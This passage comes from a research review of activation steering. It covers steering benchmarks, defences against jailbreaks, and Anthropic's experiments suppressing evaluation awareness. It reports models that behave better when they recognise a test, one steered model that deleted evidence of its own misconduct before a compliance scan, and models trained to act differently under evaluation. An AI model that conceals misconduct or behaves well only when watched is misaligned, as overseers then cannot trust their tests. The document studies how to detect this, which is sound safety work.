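| Qwen2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −0.073 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.003 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −0.053 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

All eight pairs failed the first gate. CAA passed the second gate on every model, while ITI did not pass it on any. Only CAA on Gemma passed the third. Ding and colleagues conclude that steering does not yet meet the requirements for reliable deployment.

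Steering raised the target probability in all eight pairs, so the failures at the first gate don't mean it had no effect. The Llama models started at 0.65 or more and gained less than the required 0.15. Gemma gained enough but started so low that it never reached the required 0.70. The researchers set these thresholds by inspecting results on development data, and different thresholds could have changed the verdict. The accuracies move in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions, so three more correct answers would be enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

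### What retention can hide

A more serious problem with the third gate is that the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Every steered model scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on them, and guessing between two options would score about 0.50. If the models couldn't read the questions, these scores don't show whether steering is robust, because no steering vector can help a model choose the right answer to a question it doesn't understand.

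A model that is guessing scores about 0.50, so its retention depends only on its score on unaltered questions, and a lower score there gives higher retention. A pair that scored 0.77 on unaltered questions would have a retention of 0.50 / 0.77 = 0.65 and fail, while a pair that scored 0.58 would have a retention of 0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86 and pass. The only pair to pass the gate, CAA on Gemma, had the lowest score on unaltered questions. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, slightly below chance, but its retention was still 0.83. Without the encoded questions, seven of the eight pairs would have passed.

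The paper's activation measurements fit this explanation. ITI changed Llama 2 13B's activations in a more consistent direction on the encoded questions than on ordinary ones, yet the score fell to chance. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that a consistent internal effect doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. Alternatively, encoding may have made the questions hard for the model to tell apart, so steering affected them all in much the same way.

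Retention is also hard to interpret when the model can read the question, because it is calculated without the unsteered model's score. When an added instruction imposed a standpoint, Llama 2 7B's score with CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.63, a retention of 0.82. If the same instruction lowered the unsteered model's score from 0.65 to 0.51, steering would still add 0.12. But if the unsteered model's score stayed at 0.65, steering would now lower the score by 0.02. Retention would be 0.82 in both cases. The paper's tables of stress results list only steered models, so they don't show how the instruction affected the unsteered model.

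A rise in score can also be misread. When the researchers assigned Llama 2 13B a role, CAA's score rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The role may have made the model more inclined to refuse even without steering, in which case the rise is not evidence that the vector worked better.

A stress test needs scores with and without steering on both unaltered and stressed inputs. For each type of input, the steered score minus the unsteered score measures the effect of steering. If the unsteered model scores no better than chance on the stressed inputs, a comprehension check can show whether it understood the questions.

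Dividing the gain under stress by the gain on unaltered inputs would be an improvement on retention, but this ratio is unstable when the gains are small. CAA raised Qwen's target probability by only 0.04, so a chance difference of 0.02 under stress would change the ratio by 0.5. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also objects that a single gain ratio cannot separate potency from efficacy. In a new setting, a vector might need more strength to reach the same effect, or it might be unable to reach that effect at any strength. A test at one fixed strength can show that the vector fails at that strength, which is what a developer about to use it needs to know, but it can't show which of these is the cause.

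The published data also contain an apparent error. For Llama 2 7B, every score for hallucination on unaltered questions is identical to the corresponding score for corrigibility, with and without steering and for all four methods in the wider benchmark. The hallucination scores are probably the wrong ones, because they give one of the other methods an accuracy of 0.28 with the full data and 0.73 with a tenth of it, and removing most of the data is unlikely to raise accuracy that much. The error doesn't affect the eight-pair comparison, which uses only refusal questions, but it makes the drops reported for hallucination on this model unreliable.

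*FaithSteer-BENCH* is right to require a single steering strength and to report the worst case as well as the average. However, its conclusion about robustness is based mostly on one stress test that the models may not have understood, and all its tests are multiple choice.

### Steering that held up or helped

Some of the changes in *FaithSteer-BENCH* had little effect. The eight pairs kept 98% to 104% of their scores when the vectors were built from a tenth of the data, and 85% to 103% after translation into Chinese. In SteerScope, A-PSR also kept most of its effect in other languages. Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction carried over to four new settings on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a summary of that work, they estimate about a 40% chance that their approach could run permanently without recalibration for each deployment.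 They leave open whether someone who knows how it works could defeat it.

Steering can also make a model safer under attack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested CAA vectors for a range of behaviours on six models. Depending on the vector, the success rate of hostile prompts rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The effect was largely predictable from how closely the vector pointed towards the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, under one type of hostile prompt, vectors closer to that direction lowered the success rate more, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95.

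The effect was easier to predict than to remove. When the researchers removed the refusal component from each vector, the average change in success rate shrank by only about 15–25% in those five models. Refusal may involve more than one direction, or later layers may recreate the removed component. The improvements also had a drawback in at least one case, where a vector that pointed towards refusal made the Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests.

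A method designed for defence can avoid some of this cost. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the other characters it can adopt. The method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for how far each activation extends along this direction. With v scaled to a length of 1, it replaces h with

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

If τ is 1, the method raises an activation's component along the direction from −1 to 1 but leaves a component of 3 unchanged. The researchers applied this at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on 1,100 hostile prompts based on personas. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The model used to judge the answers agreed with a person on 91.6% of the 200 answers used to check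 it.

This is strong evidence that steering can reduce harmful answers in fairly large models without the usual damage. But the prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time on the unsteered models, so a 60% cut still leaves them succeeding roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on the same kind of hostile prompts and the same four benchmarks. They then tried the chosen settings in a few case studies, but the 60% figure is the best result of a search, and testing fixed settings on other kinds of attack could show a smaller reduction.

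*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the steering vector depend on the input. It computes the vector by multiplying each activation by a learned matrix, which the researchers constrain to give almost zero for harmless prompts. In a two-dimensional example, harmless activations might look like (3, 0) and hostile ones like (3, 2). A matrix that multiplies a refusal vector r by the second number would add nothing to the harmless activation and 2r to the hostile one. As the researchers raised the steering strength, the model resisted more attacks of every type they tried, while its performance on ordinary tasks stayed level. The comparison methods lost performance on those tasks as they made the model safer.

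*AlphaSteer* depends on the model representing hostile prompts differently from harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé's two-dimensional plots suggest that this isn't always the case, although a learned matrix can use differences that such plots leave out. Goyal and Daumé also warn that steering tuned on known hostile prompts may not work against new ones. Researchers could test this by choosing the steering setting on some types of attack and then running it, unchanged, on other types.

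## Steering in developers' own safety assessments

Developers also steer models to test them, with no plan to release the steered version. They do this because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be the only reason it behaves well in a safety test. If so, the test overstates how safe the model will be in ordinary use.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers also correctly labelled current safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represents these as artificial.

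A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the answers that mention a test and scoring the rest doesn't rule out the effect of recognition. Steering may help with this problem. The developer finds a direction that correlates with recognising a test, subtracts it while the model takes the test, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on the recognition.

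Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that some models comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences. A test can therefore understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Anthropic ran the steering experiments because it had found that, during training, the model became more likely to say it was being tested, and features related to fake or fictional content became more active on the test prompts.

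Anthropic weakened 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text, and excluded garbled answers.

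The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity for misconduct. The table shows the results for these "honeypots" and for two other sets of scenarios.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
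| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions.

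This is reasonable evidence that the directions mattered, but ten controls are few. A vector no different from its controls would still have the largest effect of the eleven about one time in eleven, and Anthropic tried 14 vectors. The evidence is stronger because several of those vectors produced misconduct and none of the controls did. However, the controls matched the length of the feature vectors but not the varying lengths of the four prompt-based vectors, so the experiment doesn't show what random vectors of those lengths would have done.

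In one honeypot, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic weakened a vector for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic saw this as a sign that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have just impaired the model's reasoning.

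The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which another AI model leads it through long scenarios. They used 50 audit prompts and a lower steering strength, because the higher one degraded the model in long conversations. Several vectors increased behaviour that the auditor flagged as misaligned, and the strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one case, it wrote that using certain data would violate the stated policy and then used the data anyway, so confusion is a poor explanation for that case.

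Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that this explains only part of its improvement over earlier models. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering. This comparison relies on the steering having removed most of the recognition. If it removed only some, Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misbehaviour in situations that seem real could be higher than 8–9%.

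A snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training reacted more strongly to steering. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often in the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic took the final model's weaker reaction as a sign that later training had also improved its behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

### The 2026 system cards

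Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased modestly, and little else changed. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or asking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real conditions. thezvi writes that it should not be very hard to test which explanation is right.

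The same card contains indirect evidence on this point. Anthropic monitored features for test awareness during the training of Opus 4.6 and found that they sometimes became active when the model was stuck. When a database was empty, for example, the model raised the possibility that this was a test scenario. The features may therefore respond to a general sense that something is wrong, which a model also needs outside tests.

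Anthropic used better controls for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It built three vectors from paired prompts: one for recognising a test, one for knowing that outputs are monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. It built the control vectors the same way, from neutral pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers steered at all layers, at about the highest strength that kept garbled answers negligible.

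Weakening any of the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits and made the model mention tests less often. Cooperation with misuse increased most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The neutral vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The steered model still behaved better overall than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results come from an early version of Mythos Preview, so they don't describe the released model exactly.

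Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words to measure how often this model recognised that it was being tested. The tool found such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, usually with no mention of it in what the model wrote, and in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns of internal coding work. The model therefore detected some difference between the audits and ordinary work, although coding sessions rarely involve the high stakes of an audit.

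The same three vectors had a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, extends the method to grader awareness, a model's recognition that its work will be scored. Steering against this awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. Grader awareness had risen during training and was lower in deployment settings.

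In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead analysed the model's internals using descriptions of activations, without a steering test. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning. In some, the model silently took the situation for a test and behaved well. In others, it decided that a scenario was a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Descriptions like these can show that a model recognised a test, but not what it would have done if it hadn't.

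*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay from November, makes a similar complaint about the next card. It notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts contained signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet according to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a developer has more reason to measure the effect of evaluation awareness as it shapes more of a model's choices in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

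### Models with a known tendency

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it never recognised a test, so researchers have no correct answer to check these experiments against. They can get around this by training a model to behave differently in tests and then checking whether steering exposes the difference.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2025 paper by Hua, Qin and colleagues, tested steering on a model trained to behave differently during evaluations. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it used Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also described a cue that always meant an evaluation. The researchers then rewarded the model for using type hints in evaluation settings. After this training, it used them more often in evaluations than in deployment.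 Steering made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present.

The researchers built the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training. A developer checking a new model would also need a vector that doesn't depend on examples of the hidden behaviour, since they wouldn't know what that behaviour was. The result shows that the method can work, but type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers taught on purpose. It is less clear that steering would expose a harmful tendency that developed on its own.

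*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. Its researchers trained a model to produce a marker when it detects a test, so that they could observe recognition directly. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation pushed the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The best steering vector that preserved performance worked less well than the prompts.

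Changing the prompt may therefore be a useful second method. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which covers a range of open-weight models, reports that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was. It also reports that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models. If a more plausible task and a steering vector both make a model behave worse, damage from steering is a less likely explanation, because changing the task does not edit the activations directly.

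### Revealed behaviour, damage or a missed target

There are three main explanations for why a steered model behaves worse. The steering may have revealed how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real, it may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the direction may contain something besides test recognition that supports good behaviour. Anthropic thought the third explanation unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because neither the prompts nor the features seemed to refer to ethics. But a direction can protect against misuse without encoding ethics. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also help a model detect a fraudulent email, and weakening it could make the model easier to deceive in real use. The increases in cooperation with misuse fit this explanation about as well as they fit the first.

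A developer could separate these explanations by applying the same steering in situations the model takes to be real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 6% of similar scenarios that it doesn't recognise. If steering only removes recognition, the first rate should rise to about 6% and the second should stay the same. If the rates rise to 6% and 11%, the steering is also making the model worse in some other way, and the rise in the first rate is not evidence of hidden behaviour. The scenarios need to be equally tempting, so ideally they would come in pairs that differ only in the details that reveal a test.

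Control vectors and ability tests help to rule out damage to the model. The control vectors should disturb the model's predictions as much as the real vector does, for the reasons given earlier. The ability tests should include long tasks with tools, because much of the misconduct appeared in them. Neither check deals with a vector that makes the model less suspicious without harming its other abilities.

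If steering against test recognition doesn't change behaviour, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or steering may not have removed the recognition. A drop in how often the model mentions tests doesn't show which explanation is right. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its spoken awareness of tests but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. The small changes in that model's behaviour could therefore underestimate the effect of removing the awareness. To check whether steering removed the recognition, a developer needs a separate measure of it, built from different data. A classifier that reads activations along the steered direction isn't suitable, because its score would fall even if the model still recognised the test in some other way.

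The financial crimes result for Sonnet 4.5 is also easy to misread, because the model mentioned a test in only 10% of those scenarios and steering may have had little recognition to remove. It is more reassuring that the model never misbehaved in the other 90% either, though it may have recognised some of those tests without saying so. Small samples also limit such conclusions, since no misconduct in 50 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

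Researchers can test a steering procedure on a model they have trained to have a known tendency. If the procedure exposes that tendency, a null result on a new model is stronger evidence that the new model lacks it. Researchers should also run the procedure on a model trained to behave equally well in both settings. If steering makes that model misbehave, the procedure can cause misbehavior as well as reveal it.

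Anthropic's experiments make it likely that recognising tests improves Claude's behaviour somewhat, at least in some scenarios. They don't provide a reliable estimate of how often Claude would misbehave in real use. The misbehaviour rate measured under steering would be too high if steering damaged the model or made it less suspicious, and too low if Claude still partly recognised the tests.

### Steering in a released product

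One well-documented plan to use steering in a commercial model was meant to make the model less useful for certain work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary of the original system card, Anthropic intended to limit the model's ability on such tasks, without telling users, by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

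In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that the plan drew strong criticism and that Anthropic changed it within 48 hours. Anthropic writes in the updated card that, under the revised safeguard, the web, desktop and mobile apps pass such requests to a Claude Opus model and tell the user. The original plan listed three techniques, so the traffic estimate doesn't show how many requests Anthropic would have steered, or whether it steered any before the change.

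Hidden steering of this kind would also interfere with outside testing. A researcher measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI development might have received deliberately weakened answers and reported them as the model's best work.

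## What to fix in advance, report and claim

A paper over-claims when it states a stronger conclusion than its tests can support. This can happen even when the steering experiment is sound and every number is correct. For example, the abstract may present a narrow result as a broad one.

### Five routes to over-claiming

The simplest way to overclaim is to present a test score as a finding about behaviour. The abstract by Panickssery and colleagues says that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities". They tested this on ten MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects, cut down to two options, and measured the probability of the correct one. The body of the paper says more exactly that CAA "does not significantly affect MMLU performance". The difference matters because Raj chose CAA settings that kept MMLU losses small and still found a loss of about 10 points on written mathematics. Claims about the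 target behaviour can fail in the same way. The corrigibility vector that Pres and colleagues tested worked only when answer options were shown.

A paper can also present a result from particular settings as if it held for the whole method. Herbster and colleagues write that target and mirror steering "preserve general capabilities (MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval) better than uniform steering", their name for fixed steering. With the honesty vector on Llama, though, target steering lowered MMLU scores more than fixed steering did. Their list of contributions mentions this loss, but someone who read only the abstract could choose target steering for the task where it did worse.

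Papers often test small models but make claims about all models. The abstract of the CAA paper ends with the claim that the method "sheds light on how high-level concepts are represented in Large Language Models", but the experiments used Llama 2 models, mainly the chat versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. This overgeneralization is mild, because the title names Llama 2 and "sheds light" is a weak claim. Raj, who tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, warns that the results may not hold for larger models or other steering methods.

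The most important inference to examine here is the one from controllability to alignment. Herbster and colleagues tested two traits in two models under hostile system prompts and write that all methods "substantially recover alignment". They count alignment as restored if the trait score under the hostile prompt comes close to the score under a good prompt and the text stays coherent, so alignment in that sense is a score on one trait. They also write that the methods "substantially recover the target traits", which describes the result well. A method that can reduce sycophancy can usually increase it too, and Raj warns that "controllability should not be conflated with alignment".

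Finally, a paper can present a result about a steered system as if it were about the model's weights. Herbster and colleagues write that their honesty steering "restores honesty in an emergently misaligned model". The model scored higher on honesty with the vector on, but steering left the harmfully fine-tuned weights unchanged, so anyone who ran the model without the vector would get the dishonest version. It is safer to write "with the vector on, the fine-tuned model gave more honest answers on MASK".

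### Why the order of decisions matters

Researchers can get a good steering result by searching through many settings. Twenty layers, eight strengths, two choices of token positions and three sets of judge instructions make 960 combinations, and a paper may report only one. Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards.

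*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher's choices can affect a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the language model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that agreed, and presented them as a robustness check.

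Researchers using Vaccaro's template state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the sampling settings, the judge's version and instructions, the main measure, the decision rule, and a rule for broken answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A plan can leave a choice until later if it states the rule for making it, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot study is above 90%. For steering, Pres and colleagues say researchers should also state which properties of the steered answers would make the method a success or a failure.

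*SteerCheck* shows that this is practical for steering. It preregistered its thresholds, kept the failed and aborted runs, and did not change its original negative verdict after a later analysis changed how it interpreted one group of control directions.

Publishing the code alone lets other people reproduce the final experiment, but it doesn't show whether the researchers tried and dropped any of the other 959 combinations.

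### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a team has built a vector for a chat model with 8 billion parameters and wants to write, "Our vector makes the model more honest." The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first rewrites the claim so that a test could prove it wrong: "With the vector on, the model more often admits a recorded mistake when the affected user asks about it." This version specifies what to count, though it leaves out other kinds of honesty, such as admitting ignorance. The team then sets a limit for each test and registers the plan.

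Each of the 2,000 scenarios includes a record of something the assistant got wrong. Of these, 400 are for building the vector, 200 for choosing the setting, 400 for checking the judge and 1,000 for the final test. Variations on the same scenario stay in the same group, because near-copies of the training scenarios in the final test would make it too easy.

The team tries 30 settings, combining six layers with five strengths, on the 200 scenarios set aside for this. It considers only settings that keep the text coherent and lower accuracy on a separate set of MMLU questions by less than 3 points. The best of these raises the judge's honesty score by 27 points. The team freezes that setting, which steers at layer 15 with strength 1.5 on every token of the answer. On the 1,000 test scenarios, the gain is 21 points. Some drop is normal because the best result among 30 settings is usually due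 partly to luck.

For the test, the model writes one answer to each scenario with the vector and one without, using the same sampling settings. The judge compares each answer with the record and finds an admission in 42% of the unsteered answers and 63% of the steered ones. Fourteen steered answers and three unsteered ones reach the length limit, and the team counts them as failures to admit the mistake, as its plan requires.

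The judge makes errors, so people rate both answers to each of the 400 scenarios set aside for checking it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the judge's score with the formula

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the corrected share of honest answers and p is the share the judge calls honest. Of the answers that people call honest, q₁ is the share the judge also calls honest. Of those that people call dishonest, q₀ is the share the judge also calls dishonest.

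Without steering, q₀ and q₁ are both 0.90, so the corrected share is (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.40. With steering, q₁ is still 0.90, but q₀ falls to 0.70 because the steered model often apologises at length without admitting anything, and the judge counts this as an admission. The corrected share is (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.55. The gain is therefore 15 points, not the uncorrected 21. Allowing for uncertainty about the judge's error rates also widens the margin of error from about 3 points to about 10. The team checks the judge separately in each condition because a single correction for both would have missed the judge's higher error rate under steering.

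The team then tries a prompt that tells the model to be honest about its mistakes. After the same correction, the model admits 60% of them. The 5-point difference between the prompt and the vector is well within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show which is better.

As controls, the team draws 100 random vectors and 100 label-flipped ones, matches them to the real vector on KL divergence, and runs them on 200 of the test scenarios. None of the random vectors has an effect as large as the real vector's, but three of the label-flipped ones do. The p-value for the label-flipped group is (3 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.04, just below the limit of 0.05. This pass is provisional because the judge was too lenient towards answers written with the real vector, and the team never checked the judge on the controls' answers.

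A vector that made the model apologise for everything would also raise the number of admissions, so the team adds 500 scenarios in which the assistant made no mistake and counts false admissions. It also tests the model on knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests. It runs 300 of the test scenarios twice, once translated into Spanish and once with a system prompt that tells the model to hide its mistakes. People rate the answers about mistakes in these extra tests. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

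| Test | Limit set in advance | Change with steering, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits recorded mistakes | Gain of at least 10, interval above 0 | +15 (5 to 25) | Pass |
| Admits mistakes it didn't make | Interval below +5 | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.0) | Pass |
| MMLU, 1,500 questions | Interval above −3 | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) | Pass |
| GSM8K, 1,000 problems | Interval above −3 | −7.0 (−9.4 to −4.6) | Fail |
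| Complies with harmful requests | Interval below +3 | +1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) | Pass |
| Complies with harmful requests in jailbreaks | Interval below +3 | +9.0 (5.5 to 12.5) | Fail |
| Admits recorded mistakes, in Spanish | Interval above 0 | +14 (8 to 20) | Pass |
| Admits recorded mistakes, told to hide them | Interval above 0 | +3.0 (−1.1 to 7.1) | Fail |

After seeing these results, the team may suspect that a strength of 1 would have passed the mathematics test. It can try that, but the 1,000 scenarios would then have helped to choose the setting, and a new claim would need new test data. The results it has permit something like this:

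> In one 8-billion-parameter model, at one fixed setting, the vector raised the share of answers that admit a recorded mistake from 40% to 55% (95% interval for the gain: 5 to 25 points). An instruction to be honest had a similar effect. The gain held in Spanish, but we could not show a gain when the system prompt told the model to hide mistakes. The vector lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 7 points and raised compliance with jailbreaks by 9 points.

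This is much longer than "our vector makes the model more honest", but a developer could decide from it whether to use the vector.

### Evidence and wording for the six claims

Reproducible wording would be easier if researchers chose their wording according to the kind of claim they are making. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that a paper state which level of claim its evidence supports and why it doesn't yet support a stronger one. The table applies this recommendation to the six claims that "steering works" can contain.

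| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A test score moved | Held-out questions, one frozen setting, a comparison with no steering, and an interval | "Steering raised the score on this test by x points." |
| The written answers changed | Answers the steered model writes itself, a coherence check, and a judge checked against people | "With the vector on, the model did this more often in answers to prompts of this kind." |
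| The intended concept caused the change | Random and label-flipped controls with equal KL divergence, and a test that separates the concept from likely substitutes | "The effect exceeded that of the controls, and this alternative did not explain it." |
| Little else changed | Tests of knowledge, long written tasks, refusal and other safety behaviour, at the same setting | "These abilities and behaviours stayed within these limits." |
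| The effect holds on new and hostile inputs | Changed inputs and unfamiliar attacks, with and without steering, at the same setting | "The effect held under these changes and failed under those." |
| The steered system is safer in use | The complete product, with its prompts, tools and users, compared with and without steering | "In this product, steering lowered the rate of this harm from a to b." |

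A strong result in one row can't make up for a failure in another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into one risk score, because a good result can then hide a serious weakness. *FaithSteer-BENCH* avoids this by requiring a steering setting to pass every gate. In the invented example, averaging the eight tests would hide the jailbreaks.

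### From the model to the deployed system

The last row of the table needs a different kind of evidence from the others. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around them, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and the people who oversee the system. They give the example of two medical assistants that run on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction at once, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone could show which assistant behaves better.

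Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models with four system prompts, collecting 180 answers. Two raters who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer scored it from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check it. A prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts, so the effect of a system prompt depends on the model. However, each of these scores is an average of only 12 answers, and helping users check an answer is a small part of alignment.

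A steering vector belongs in this formula too, because changing the prompt or tools used with it could change its effect.

The formula shows that tests of a model can't settle how a product will behave, but it doesn't show how much they miss, and critics have a point there. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the objection that only model-level tests are cheap and uniform enough to compare many developers' models. They accept that comparison matters, but call such tests a proxy of limited validity and propose testing models inside a few standard setups. They also discuss the objection that companies already measure their products in use. They reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not necessarily whether it meets its users' needs.

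That answer is weaker against a company that measures misbehaviour directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. A model judge then counts several kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, where they could, on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across 60 predictions, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

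The study also reports that the data didn't support its preregistered hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming every rate stays the same. One kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers instead of 1.7. The method replays only one answer at a time, so it doesn't capture how users respond to the new model.

Replaying conversations would suit steering well, because a developer could run the same conversations with and without the steering vector. Outside researchers could use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but still useful predictions in OpenAI's tests. But measuring rare harms takes a lot of data. If a steered model misbehaves in none of 30,000 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000.

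Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that if every test contains signs that it is a test, no way of scoring the results can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it notices those signs. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a test was obvious and less reliably when the signs were subtle. Under this argument, tests can still find failures and measure behaviour within the conditions they cover. The argument also assumes that the model recognises the tests, which is less likely with replayed conversations, where the models in OpenAI's study seemed to suspect a test about as rarely as they did in real use.

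### What a report must state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) sorts general advice on evaluating AI into categories that run from the goals of an evaluation to the publication of its results. Steering adds details of its own, without which nobody can repeat the experiment or judge how far the result extends. A report should state:

- the data behind the vector, including who or what wrote it, and how the researchers kept it apart from the test data;
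- the exact model version, the layer and the token positions;
- the steering strength, together with the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation at that layer, since Raj points out that the same strength can mean different things in different models;
- the number of settings, prompts and models the researchers tried, including those they abandoned;
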